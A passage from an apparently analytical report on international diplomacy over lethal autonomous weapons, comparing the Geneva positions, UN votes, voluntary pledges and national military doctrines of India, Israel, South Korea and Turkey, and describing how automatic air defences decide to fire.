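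The example does not fit the complaint well, because a drone being jammed is already on an operation and the requirement would apply to it with or without the missing words. Jamming is a better argument against the requirement itself. If a weapon needs a person's permission to do something and jamming prevents anyone from reaching it, the weapon has to operate without that permission.

By 4 September Turkey had refined this concern into a reservation about paragraph 36D, which bars a weapon from materially changing its own mission parameters without human involvement. Turkey understands the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

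Navigation is uncontroversial, because steering is not one of the critical functions. Self-protection covers a wider range of actions. Suppose an armed uncrewed aircraft is patrolling off a disputed coast when jamming cuts its link and a missile battery on the shore starts tracking it. To protect itself, the aircraft could fly home, release decoys or fire at the battery. The first two would normally harm nobody, but firing would be an attack on a crewed position, and if the two countries are at peace it might start a war. Turkey's wording covers all three actions if somebody authorised them before take-off.

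The moral case for automatic defence is also weaker here than for a missile shield. A close-in gun fires without waiting because a missile could otherwise hit a ship full of people, whereas the aircraft has nobody on board. Keeping the aircraft is a military advantage, so a commander may count it when judging proportionality, but civilian deaths that might be proportionate to saving a ship's crew could easily be excessive when only a drone is at stake.

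Turkey's reading of the paragraph is sound. An aircraft that fires back under orders given before take-off does not change the mission's parameters, even if the orders were unwise. Limits on what the aircraft may hit, and where, have to come from elsewhere in the text or from IHL. But parameters can be very wide. For example, a person can take ten seconds to authorise an aircraft to defend itself against anything that tracks it within 200 km, and that order counts as a parameter.

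Turkey did not say whose protection it meant by "self-protection". A navy could use the term for an automatic gun that protects its own ship, which hardly anyone in Geneva wants to ban. An army might stretch it to cover a vehicle that shoots at approaching soldiers. Paragraph 36D would not distinguish between the two cases, because it deals with changes to a mission, not targets.

### Control that need not be constant

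Turkey also said that the text's references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It had asked the chair in August to restore a sentence to this effect and welcomed his recognition that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly".

Other governments shared the concern. One delegate, whom the UN transcript excerpt does not identify, argued that constant human control would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. This is true almost by definition, but few delegations were asking for constant control. Cuba came close on 31 August, when it wanted the characterization to include meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life, including while it selects and attacks targets.

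It is harder to settle how indirect control can become before it stops being control. Turkey's reservation rules out the strictest answer but doesn't give another. An officer who watches a battery's screen and can halt an engagement has fairly direct control, and much more than one who approved the battery's settings last month. INHR, an organisation that runs dialogues among specialists from states with AI weapons, warned the same meeting that a system may remain nominally under human control while pursuing its objective in ways the commander never intended.

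Turkey had sounded more demanding in 2025. Its *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace*, which covers military AI in general, calls for human control, judgement, oversight and accountability to remain central to decision-making. Turkey warned that a system's wrong decision could cause civilian casualties and leave it unclear who was responsible. To address this, it suggested registration systems to trace how decisions were made, and clearer rules on responsibility in national and international law.

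The two positions are only just compatible. A government can want humans to stay central and still refuse to let a Geneva document define what that means. But clarifying international law usually involves writing a text that states then treat as law, and in 2026 Turkey took care that this document would not be treated that way.

### Who chooses the target, and when

Turkey's one firm demand about the characterization, made in August, was that the exclusion for weapons with specific targets chosen by people be "preserved in full".

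Brazil wanted to narrow the exclusion. Its delegate accepted that the exclusion was meant for fire-and-forget weapons, which fly for a short time after launch, but said it could also exempt a loitering munition that searches for its assigned target for hours or days while the situation around the target changes. Brazil proposed requiring people to determine the time and circumstances of the engagement as well.

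An officer may, for example, assign a munition to a particular tank in an empty field. If the tank is beside a school four hours later, the target is the same, but the officer's judgement about the risk to civilians is out of date.

Another unidentified delegation objected when the words "and the moment of engagement" appeared in a draft. According to the UN transcript, it said that a person who picks the target has already made the critical judgement. That description fits a homing missile with a 30-second flight well, but it fits Brazil's munition poorly, because the operator has chosen the target but not what will be standing next to it.

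The adopted paragraph apparently includes a timing requirement, according to the Japanese press paraphrase quoted earlier. If so, the exclusion is narrower than the one Turkey defended in August, and a munition that searches for its assigned tank for hours may count as a LAWS. Turkey's delegate nevertheless began the 4 September statement by promising not to talk about paragraph 25, and did not object to the timing requirement. Turkey may have decided that the classification matters little when the rules attached to it add nothing to existing law.

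### Industry and source code

Turkey's last reservation is that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or oblige anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

Governments have good reasons to keep a weapon's source code and training data secret. The code could show an enemy how to fool the weapon, and the data might reveal which vehicles it recognises badly. If a company had to hand them over, a competitor could also copy its product.

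But secrecy makes the weapon harder for a buyer to assess. If a foreign manufacturer withholds the training data, South Korea's legal reviewers cannot easily tell whether it included school buses, for example. They can still test the weapon against many kinds of vehicle, at night, in rain and among civilian traffic, but the tests will cover only situations that somebody thought of.

In 2025 Turkey suggested recording how AI systems reach their decisions, which would help investigators after a mistake. This doesn't conflict with the reservation as long as the records stay with the state that used the weapon, but people outside that state might then not learn what went wrong.

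### A basis for further work, but not for a treaty

In the same statement, Turkey called the elements a solid basis for future work but said they should not be a basis for a legally binding instrument. It prefers a framework, developed by consensus within the CCW, that records where states agree.

Turkey's recorded opposition to a treaty goes further than the clause it proposed for all parties, which leaves a treaty possible by stating that the elements are "without prejudice" to the nature of any future instrument. The Review Conference's mandate in November followed the clause's neutral approach, and neither Turkey nor any other party blocked it.

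Turkey's statement does not bind any other state. Turkey asked for it to appear in the meeting's record and on the convention's website, and the chair agreed. No other delegation endorsed or disputed it at that meeting. If the GGE drafts a protocol, Turkey can cite its reservations as long-standing positions, but it will have to argue for them again.

### Defence stated and unstated

The general wording of South Korea's and Turkey's positions allows a missile shield to fire automatically. Only Turkey's position mentions defence, in a phrase about self-protection. The table applies each position to a missile battery in automatic mode and to a loitering munition that an army sends across a border during a war to hunt for radars.

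| Position | Mentions defence | Missile battery | Radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: ban only LAWS that by nature cannot comply with IHL | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| South Korea: human involvement depends on the case | No | May need no approval for each shot | May need no approval for each shot |
| Turkey: no constant direct control | No | Can run in automatic mode | Can search out of contact |
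| Turkey: self-protection within authorised parameters | Yes | Covered if it protects itself or its unit | Covered only when it is under threat |

Only one position mentions defence, and it gives the munition the least freedom. A munition that attacks a radar to clear the way for bombers is not protecting itself, so its owner would have to rely on one of the general positions. Those treat defensive weapons and weapons that search for targets alike, as long as their use complies with IHL.

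General wording suits a government that owns both kinds of weapon, because the government doesn't have to request an exemption and face questions about it. But every other party to the convention can rely on the same wording for its own weapons, including autonomous ones that South Korean and Turkish air defences may one day have to shoot down.

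## Votes and voluntary pledges

The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These votes put governments' positions on record in a way that the Geneva talks do not, because the talks work by consensus. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members, votes on each text in early November, and the full Assembly (the plenary) votes again in December.

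In the table, totals give votes for, against and abstaining. A dash means that a state's individual vote is unconfirmed.

| Vote | Total | India | Israel | South Korea | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | 164–5–8 | Against | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| 2023, plenary | 152–4–11 | Against | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| 2024, First Committee | 161–3–13 | – | – | – | – |
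| 2024, plenary | 166 for | – | – | – | – |
| 2025, First Committee | 156–5–8 | For | – | – | – |
| 2025, plenary | 164–6–7 | For | Against | For | Abstained |
| 2026, First Committee | 163 for | – | – | – | – |

The first roll call is in the official record, the United Nations' *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). The 2025 plenary votes come from a United Nations press release, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which lists only the states that voted against or abstained. India and South Korea are not listed, so they presumably voted in favour, although they could have been absent. The 2026 figure comes from an undated Stop Killer Robots headline, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the number doesn't match any of the earlier votes.

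Turnout affects these totals about as much as opinion does. In 2023 the resolution had 12 fewer supporters in the plenary than in the committee, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), but ten fewer states voted. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that support rose between the committee and the plenary in 2024 because five small delegations, including Botswana and Grenada, added their votes. The rise in the plenary total from 152 to 166 is therefore weak evidence of growing support. In the committee, support fell from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024, the figure in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

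### How the four explained their votes

In 2023 only Russia defended autonomous weapons, telling the committee that they play an important role in defence and make fewer errors than people. India, Israel and Turkey objected mainly to the Assembly taking up the subject.

India said a parallel process would duplicate the Geneva group's work. It also complained that the text went beyond "lethal" weapons and mentioned ideas nobody had agreed on, such as regional stability. Israel likewise wanted to keep the word "lethal" and warned against a rival forum. Turkey said LAWS without meaningful human control were undesirable and conflicted with IHL, but that existing law was enough to address them. It wanted a code of conduct and confidence-building measures before anything binding.

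South Korea voted in favour, although its view of where states should negotiate was nearly the same as that of a state that voted against. It wanted the GGE to remain "the central and unique forum" and thought an arbitrary deadline would not help.

In separate votes, India, Israel and Turkey abstained on all four operative paragraphs, including one asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. No state opposed that request. India then voted against the resolution as a whole, which suggests that it objected more to the General Assembly's involvement than to what the Assembly was asking for.

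India had changed its vote by November 2025. In its explanation of vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. It abstained only on a paragraph about human rights law, which it considered outside the committee's remit. The resolution suited India better than a rival process would have, because the Assembly used it to call on the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations".

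Israel moved the other way, from abstaining to voting against the 2025 text in the plenary. The United States and Russia also voted against it. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, now objected to language that CCW parties had not agreed on and called the Assembly's own consultations unhelpful, according to the machine-generated UN transcript. Israel's earlier warning about a parallel forum is consistent with its vote but doesn't explain why it stopped abstaining.

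### Why the forum matters

India or Israel can block a treaty alone in the CCW, but either would need the support of a large part of the membership to block one in the General Assembly. Assembly resolutions on disarmament aren't binding, but a majority can use one to open negotiations and another to adopt the resulting treaty.

The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after negotiators had failed to reach consensus. Ten years later, Cuba was still complaining to the First Committee about a "premature vote". India has never joined the treaty, which binds only the states that join, and still abstains on the yearly resolution supporting it.

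A state could treat an autonomous weapons treaty in the same way, but staying out would have drawbacks. If Germany joined a treaty that restricted exports, for example, a Turkish or South Korean manufacturer might lose access to German sensors. Allies might also refuse to take part in operations that used a banned weapon. A state that owns such weapons therefore has reason to prefer a forum where it can veto the text over one where it can only decline to sign.

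A better argument for negotiating in Geneva than the veto is that military powers attend and bring their technical experts. A treaty written without them might misjudge what a missile battery can safely do. But more than 60 UN members are not parties to the CCW, and these weapons could be used against them. Egypt told the committee in 2023 that progress in Geneva was minimal because some states still believed they could keep an absolute lead in the technology.

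The Assembly's 2024 resolution set up informal consultations, open to all UN members, which took place in New York in May 2025. Russia later said that only a limited number of states had taken part and that they had repeated well-known positions. At the meeting, a British-led group of states praised the CCW as the best chance of progress. The campaign group Article 36 argues in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025) that these states' real aim was to prevent discussion of the subject outside the CCW.

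### The 2025 call to negotiate

Support for negotiations in Geneva is a better test of a state's commitment to that forum. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the chair's text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey did not join the statement.

The number 42 refers to two slightly different groups. Article 36's list from September has 39 CCW parties and three observer states. In November the State of Palestine, Pakistan and 40 other parties set out the same position in a working paper, and Kiribati and Thailand associated themselves with it as observers. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined by then, and Malawi was no longer listed.

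South Korea and Turkey instead joined a 15-state explanation of position that Britain read to the First Committee that November. The 15 supported the Assembly's call for the GGE to complete its work. They insisted that any future negotiations take place within the CCW and "not prejudge the nature of their outcome", and they looked forward to agreeing on next steps at the 2026 Review Conference. Turkey still abstained on the resolution in the plenary, as did Poland, another of the 15.

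South Korea could have endorsed the call to negotiate without contradicting its explanation, since Bulgaria, Finland and Sweden signed both documents. Both favour the CCW, but the 42 states that signed the call were ready to start negotiating from the existing text, while the 15 that signed the explanation said only that the GGE should finish it.

Serious security concerns do not explain why the four countries are absent. Finland joined despite its long land border with Russia. Pakistan is an even closer comparison, because it has fought several wars with India and both have nuclear weapons. At the 2023 meeting, Pakistan, India, Israel and South Korea abstained on resolutions supporting the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Pakistan said it needs mines to guard long borders with no natural obstacles. Turkey abstained on the cluster munitions resolution but voted for the landmine one.

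Pakistan nevertheless wants a CCW protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It may think a treaty would restrain India, which has a larger budget for such weapons, more than Pakistan. Signing the call also carried little risk, since Pakistan can veto whatever the negotiators produce. India has the same veto, so fear of a bad treaty is a poor reason for it to refuse to negotiate. A state might still refuse because negotiations create pressure to accept the result, especially on states with more weapons to give up.

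### The Political Declaration and the summits

Governments that hesitate over a treaty have signed several voluntary documents on military AI. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. Endorsing states pledge to review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

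South Korea endorsed the declaration, and Israel and Turkey appear to have done so too. India did not endorse it. The principles in Israel's 2025 submission on military AI closely follow the declaration's wording.

The declaration sets standards for how carefully a government builds and runs a system, but it does not limit what the system may fire at or distinguish between defence and attack. A well-run missile battery in automatic mode could meet all of these commitments without changes. So could a border gun that shoots people, if its owner had tested it, trained its crew and judged it lawful.

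The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) address similar issues with a wider group of states. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each produced a non-binding document. The Seoul "Blueprint for Action" affirms that humans remain responsible for the use of military AI and calls for appropriate human involvement, without defining "appropriate".

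About 60 governments endorsed the outcome document in The Hague, and about as many did so in Seoul. In A Coruña only 35 signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. South Korea has supported all three documents. India has endorsed none of them, and Israel took part in the meeting in The Hague but did not sign.

### South Korea's resolution on military AI

South Korea and the Netherlands have also sponsored a separate General Assembly resolution on military AI since 2024. The 2024 version affirmed that international law applies throughout an AI system's life and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The 2025 version added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. South Korea's deputy ambassador presented these exchanges as part of a step-by-step process (Kim, *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*, 2025). The Dutch delegate told the committee that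 the sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to a machine-made transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025).

South Korea warned in 2023 against a process on autonomous weapons parallel to the CCW. It can argue that its own resolution is consistent with that warning because it covers military AI in general, including software for logistics or intelligence, and leaves autonomous weapons to the CCW. Belarus objected that existing bodies, including the GGE, should handle the subject. Russia complained that "responsible use" was a Western concept unknown to IHL.

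The plenary adopted the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel voted against it, along with Burundi, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Turkey neither opposed it nor abstained. Israel also opposed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear weapons command systems, as did France, Britain, Russia and the United States.

India supported the military AI resolution but abstained on two paragraphs that referred to human rights law, according to its second explanation of vote (India, 2025). India does not accept that human rights law creates obligations for it in armed conflict, including when it uses new technology. This position matters most for weapons used to guard a border or police a disputed territory.

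India co-sponsored the Geneva exchanges in June 2026. Its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", as NDTV reported. He also warned that the growing number of initiatives among limited groups of states carried a "real risk of fragmentation". This concern helps explain why India votes for a UN resolution on military AI but keeps away from the American declaration and the summits. Israel's approach looks like the reverse, since it opposed both UN resolutions in 2025 but used much of the declaration's language.

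### Do pledges delay binding limits?

Supporters of a treaty can reasonably suspect that voluntary pledges serve to postpone one. In 2023 Turkey said it wanted a code of conduct before a treaty, and a process without an endpoint lets participants put off a treaty for as long as they like. Egypt saw this risk the same year and asked that guidelines on military AI not prejudice efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. A government that has endorsed several declarations can also tell its parliament that it is already dealing with the problem.

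The pledges can't have caused the original deadlock, because the GGE had already failed to agree on recommendations in 2021, two years before the declaration and the first summit. Russia rejects both the pledges and a treaty, so it is not using the pledges to avoid a treaty. The consensus rule would also let any CCW party block a protocol even without the declaration.

On a more hopeful reading, states will keep these limits because they chose them and give up little by keeping them. This is plausible for testing and training, since armies don't want their batteries to shoot down their own aircraft, but it is hard to check. The declaration provides for no inspections, and outsiders would rarely learn that a crew had skipped its training.

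Political support can also disappear quickly. The United States went from supporting the autonomous weapons resolution to opposing it within two years. It also endorsed the Seoul document but did not sign the next one. Treaties are more durable, but in 2025 several countries were reportedly preparing to leave the landmine ban because they felt less secure.

The four states will probably keep whatever pledges they have made, mainly because the pledges put so few limits on a weapon once it is switched on. A state could also promise, without a treaty, that a battery in automatic mode would fire only at uncrewed objects. This would restrict the state much more, but neither the declaration nor the summit documents call for such a promise.

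## Military doctrine and national policy

A government that refuses to sign a treaty can still limit autonomous weapons through orders to its own armed forces. The United States has published such an order, with looser rules for some defensive weapons than for others. India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey have published strategies, purchasing plans and general principles, but apparently no rules for commanders on when a weapon may fire without a person's approval.

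### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies throughout the US military and replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop.

It relies mainly on procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will engage targets only within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. Lawyers must also have reviewed the weapon.

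A weapon can skip this senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement.
- It selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment, and not people.
- Its job is local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

These conditions follow the case for automatic defence closely, and an owner cannot qualify just by calling a weapon defensive.

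The border gun described earlier would need senior review because it fires at people, and the radar-hunting drone would need it because it searches for targets instead of intercepting an attack. The officials could still approve either one. The battery outside a city is a harder case because "installations with personnel" plainly covers an air base but is an odd description of a city. A state that mainly defends towns would have to rewrite the condition before copying it.

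The exception does little to protect the airliner. A piloted aircraft is equipment in the ordinary sense of the word, so a battery that engages aircraft automatically could still qualify for it. The passengers' protection comes from the rest of the directive, which requires realistic testing, trained operators, a legal review and displays that people can understand, even for exempt weapons. These requirements aim only to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The Department of Defense notes that this does not mean minimizing risk by never firing.

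The requirement for supervision is also weaker than it seems. The operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for doing so. If a ship's gun has under two seconds to deal with a Mach 3 missile, its supervisor cannot stop a mistaken engagement in time, but can perhaps prevent another.

### Protecting machines, and changing the rule

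The 2023 version added an exception for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment. This exception is looser than the one for defending people because it omits the term "local defense" and does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The rule for protecting a robot is, strangely, less demanding than the rule for protecting a crew. The American exception is still narrower than Turkey's phrase "self-protection", because it excludes people as targets and requires supervision. A drone designed to keep shooting after jamming cuts its link would have trouble meeting the supervision requirement.

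The directive also restricts how commanders use a weapon after it enters service. The heads of the US combatant commands, who direct operations in each region, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon for a purpose outside the exceptions without specific approval. The exemption would not cover a ship's crew turning an anti-missile gun on swimmers, for example. None of the Geneva proposals based on a weapon's design would restrict such a change in use, because the design stays the same.

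But the directive is an internal order, so the department can relax it. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need", which is when a commander is most likely to want an untried weapon. The government can also rewrite the directive. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest update, but on 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered a new update. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

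The January 2023 text was still in force in late July, and the revision was pending. At that time, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

Under the American definition, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The GGE's chair explained paragraph 25 of the Geneva text in nearly the same terms and also used a formation as his example.

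The American directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon choose when to fire, provided that a person chose the target, whereas the Geneva exclusion apparently requires people to decide the timing as well. A munition that circles for an hour before striking its assigned tank could therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive but count as a LAWS under the Geneva text.

### India's principles for trustworthy AI

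India's main public text on military AI is the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. The chief of defence staff and the head of the military research organisation DRDO launched it in October 2024, according to the government website IndiaAI. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) lists its five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

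An evaluator could use these five headings to reject a drone whose camera mistakes tractors for tanks. But none of them covers who approves a strike, or distinguishes a weapon that stops missiles from one that hunts radars. The American directive also has five AI principles, two of which cover matters that India's headings omit. "Responsible" requires people to exercise judgement and remain answerable for what the system does, and "governable" requires that they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An Indian evaluator might be able to consider the off switch under "safety", but would struggle to fit the commander's judgement under any of the five headings.

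India also has a Defence AI Council to give strategic direction and a Defence AI Project Agency to help carry it out. India's procurement rules, revised in April 2024, cover projects whose main product is AI output. The armed forces' 2025 capability roadmap lists what they hope to acquire over 15 years and includes uses for AI. These documents shape what India buys but give battery commanders little guidance on when to switch to automatic mode.

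Gowri, a researcher at an Indian air-power think tank, concludes that India governs defence AI through internal practice, with no enforceable rules and no statutory penalties for ignoring that practice. The law is firmer on exports. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* notes that the Foreign Trade Act and its control list cover technology that could go into autonomous weapons. These export controls do not regulate military commanders.

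MP-IDSA, a think tank funded by India's defence ministry, advises defence planners to put "meaningful human-in-the-loop controls" into any Indian autonomous prototype, which suggests that no public rule already requires them. Gowri treats the human in the loop as a starting point. As a system proves reliable, people would move from approving its decisions to supervising them, and eventually out of the loop.

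Gowri takes this progression from a business-technology article about data governance, where a mistake might corrupt a customer database that can be restored from a backup. It is a poor guide for weapons, whose mistakes can kill people. A battery may classify ten thousand tracks correctly in tests and still mistake an airliner with a broken transponder for a threat in its first week of war. Neither think tank speaks for the government, though their disagreement suggests that the question is open in Delhi.

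### The Delhi seminar

India's defence and foreign ministries held a seminar on military AI and LAWS in New Delhi from 28 to 30 January 2025. According to the programme, MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in Military Domain & Emerging Technologies* (2025), officials, officers, scientists and companies discussed the subject on the first two days. The third day was for government personnel only and opened with a session on the "determinants of our position".

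The timing suggests that the seminar contributed to India's diplomacy. India explained its definition of LAWS to the GGE about five weeks later and submitted its working paper in May. The programme does not record what was decided in the closed session, so it cannot show whether the five tests came from there.

The concept note uses the term LAWS very differently from India's diplomats. It promises a "comprehensive road map for integrating LAWS into India's defence framework". Under the definition India uses in Geneva, this would mean fielding weapons that target people without human supervision. The organisers surely meant something broader, probably any weapon with a good deal of autonomy. Most people use the term that way, but India asks other governments to stop doing so.

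The seminar did address human control. An executive of a drone manufacturer spoke about finding the "point of human control" in a system's life cycle, and about liability and accountability. This was a reasonable choice of speaker, since manufacturers know where a person can intervene in their machines. But they also have a commercial interest in placing that point early, at the design stage, where it does not slow the weapon down. India later argued in Geneva that decisions made during design and programming could help satisfy the requirement for human judgement.

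### South Korea's three stages

South Korea's defence ministry announced its Defence Innovation 4.0 plan in March 2023. The country faces North Korean missiles while its supply of conscripts shrinks, and the ministry intends to fill some of the gap with machines. Under the plan, uncrewed systems are to move from remote control to semi-autonomous operation and then towards autonomy.

These stages describe the technology the ministry wants but do not specify who approves a shot at each stage. An "autonomous" vehicle might drive itself while a soldier controls the gun, or it might control the gun as well. The plan is a ministry programme, and a field commander could not use it to determine which arrangement is allowed.

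South Korean strategy distinguishes between intercepting missiles and striking first. Its missile defences intercept missiles that North Korea has launched, while the Kill Chain, a separate set of capabilities, would destroy launchers when an attack appears imminent. The government considers both defensive because both respond to the same threat. South Korea uses the distinction to organise weapons and budgets, but not to set a different level of human control for each, although a mistaken first strike could start a war.

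The AI Framework Act, South Korea's general law on AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires human oversight of "high-impact" systems, such as software that screens job or loan applications. The Act excludes AI developed and used solely for defence or national security, within limits set by presidential decree, so its oversight requirement does not apply to purely military weapons.

South Korea's AI law leaves out military systems, as does the European Union's AI Act, and a law written for banks and hospitals would be a bad guide to missile defence. But South Korea does not appear to have published a separate rule for its military. Its armed forces may well have strict firing orders, but outsiders cannot verify this.

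### Israel's unpublished directives

Israel's defence ministry created an AI and Autonomy Administration at the beginning of 2025, within its research and development directorate. Its job is to get AI and autonomous systems developed and delivered to the army, which makes it more a supplier than a regulator. Israel has not published a general doctrine on when those systems may fire by themselves.

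When journalists reported on Lavender in April 2024, the Israeli army replied that its written directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and check that attacking it would be lawful. The directives are not public. The reply concerned software that helps people choose targets, so it does not establish which rules apply to a missile battery in automatic mode or to a munition that searches for targets on its own.

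Israel's Supreme Court has gone further than the army in stating limits publicly. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, the court held that the army may attack a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities only on well-founded information about that person, and must consider arrest where feasible. It also required an investigation afterwards. The judges were not considering autonomous weapons, but it is hard to see how a machine that fires at anyone matching a general profile could meet these requirements. The judgment binds commanders but has no bearing on a battery that shoots down rockets, so it roughly separates anti-materiel defence from attacks on people, though it uses neither term.

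Legal review is the other possible check, but Israel, like most countries, does not publish the results. Observers abroad therefore cannot tell whether, for example, a lawyer approved automatic fire by a particular battery only below a certain altitude or only away from air corridors.

### Turkey's industrial plans and NATO's principles

Turkey's public documents are mostly about developing industry and technology. The 2024 to 2028 strategic plan of the Presidency of Defence Industries, which runs the country's major arms programmes, concentrates on domestic capability and exports. The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for 2021 to 2025 is a civilian document about skills, research and the economy. Neither document gives the armed forces orders on the use of lethal force or sets a separate rule on human approval for defensive weapons.

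In August 2024 the Turkish government approved the Steel Dome, a project to connect the country's radars, guns and missiles in one network. Officials said that AI would give decision-makers a common picture of the sky in real time, which is an advisory role. But the same network could pass a target straight to a gun in automatic mode, and the announcement did not specify who would authorise that, or when.

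Turkey's most explicit commitments come from NATO. According to MP-IDSA's essay, in 2021 all the allies endorsed six principles for every military use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. "Governability" means much the same as in the American directive.

The principles do not distinguish between defence and attack or require a person to approve each shot. They are commitments by governments, so they would bind a Turkish officer only if the Turkish government turned them into orders. It may have done so, but no such order is public.

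### Home rules and Geneva positions

The table compares the main texts with the American directive. "None stated" means the public text or its published principles contain no such rule.

| Text | Status | Approval of each lethal shot | Separate treatment of defence | Binds commanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force in July 2026, revision pending | Not required | Yes, an exemption from senior review | Yes |
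| India's ETAI framework | Guidelines, 2024 | None stated | None stated | No known enforcement |
| South Korea's Defence Innovation 4.0 | Ministry plan, 2023 | None stated | None stated for autonomy | No |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Law, in force since January 2026 | Excludes purely military AI | No | No |
| Israeli army directives on targeting | Unpublished | Analysts check each target, according to the army | Unknown | Yes |
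| Turkey's AI strategy | Civilian strategy, 2021–2025 | None stated | No | No |
| NATO's AI principles | Alliance commitment, 2021 | Not required | No | Only through national orders |

India's position in Geneva depends most on what it does at home. It wants each government to regulate the use of LAWS through its own policies, and it resists international rules on development. Yet its published framework covers the evaluation of AI during development, and any rules it may have on use are not public. MP-IDSA's essay lists both India and South Korea among the states that stress "meaningful human control". This is hard to reconcile with India's request to delete "human control" from the rolling text, and with South Korea's view that the law does not always require human involvement.

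South Korea's diplomacy is more consistent with its military plans. A government working towards autonomous systems has good reason to avoid a fixed requirement for human involvement, and to support bans only on weapons that could never be lawful. Israel's insistence that each state should judge its own uses also matches its practice of keeping its rules private. Turkey is less consistent, because it asked in 2025 for clearer national rules on responsibility but has published none for its own autonomous weapons.

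Any of the four could publish its rules for approving autonomous weapons and keep the speeds, altitudes and radar signatures that govern firing secret. The American directive sets out who must approve a weapon, which uses are exempt from senior review and what happens when a commander wants to go beyond those uses, without disclosing any firing settings. All four can reasonably object that publishing such settings would help the enemy. If an attacker knows that a battery fires automatically only at objects moving faster than Mach 1, it will send something slower.

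## Air defences and sentry guns in service

Armed forces keep most of their firing orders secret, but officers, manufacturers and ministries have described much of what happens between a radar contact and a shot. They have said the most about Iron Dome, the radars and interceptor missiles that Israel has used against short-range rockets since 2011. Weapons of this kind are common, and SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences in 2017.

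### From radar contact to launch

A defensive engagement usually runs in this order:

1. A radar detects an object and starts to track it.
2. A computer decides whether the object is a threat. The American Phalanx gun, for example, checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its course will take it into the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits.
3. If the system defends a wide area, the computer predicts where the object will land. Iron Dome can then ignore a rocket that is heading for an empty field.
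4. The computer picks an interceptor and a meeting point. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes Iron Dome working through more than 800 solutions per target within a few seconds, while allowing for no-fire zones and friendly aircraft.
5. A person or the computer decides to fire.
6. The interceptor steers itself to the target.

Machines do nearly all of this work in every modern air defence. The weapons differ mainly in who takes the decision to fire.

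| Weapon | Who decides to fire | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome, as Israel operates it | An officer | Approves each interception |
| Naval close-in gun in automatic mode | The computer | Watches, and can stop it |
| Trophy, which protects tanks | The computer | Has no time to watch, but can switch it off |
| South Korean sentry gun in its fully automatic mode | The computer | Nothing |

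To protect airliners, crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system, which then fires only inside zones that should be clear. Many missile defences also send an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. SIPRI points out that this query can identify only friendly aircraft. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, an airliner, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Close-in guns seldom have the query system.

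### The officer who approves the shot

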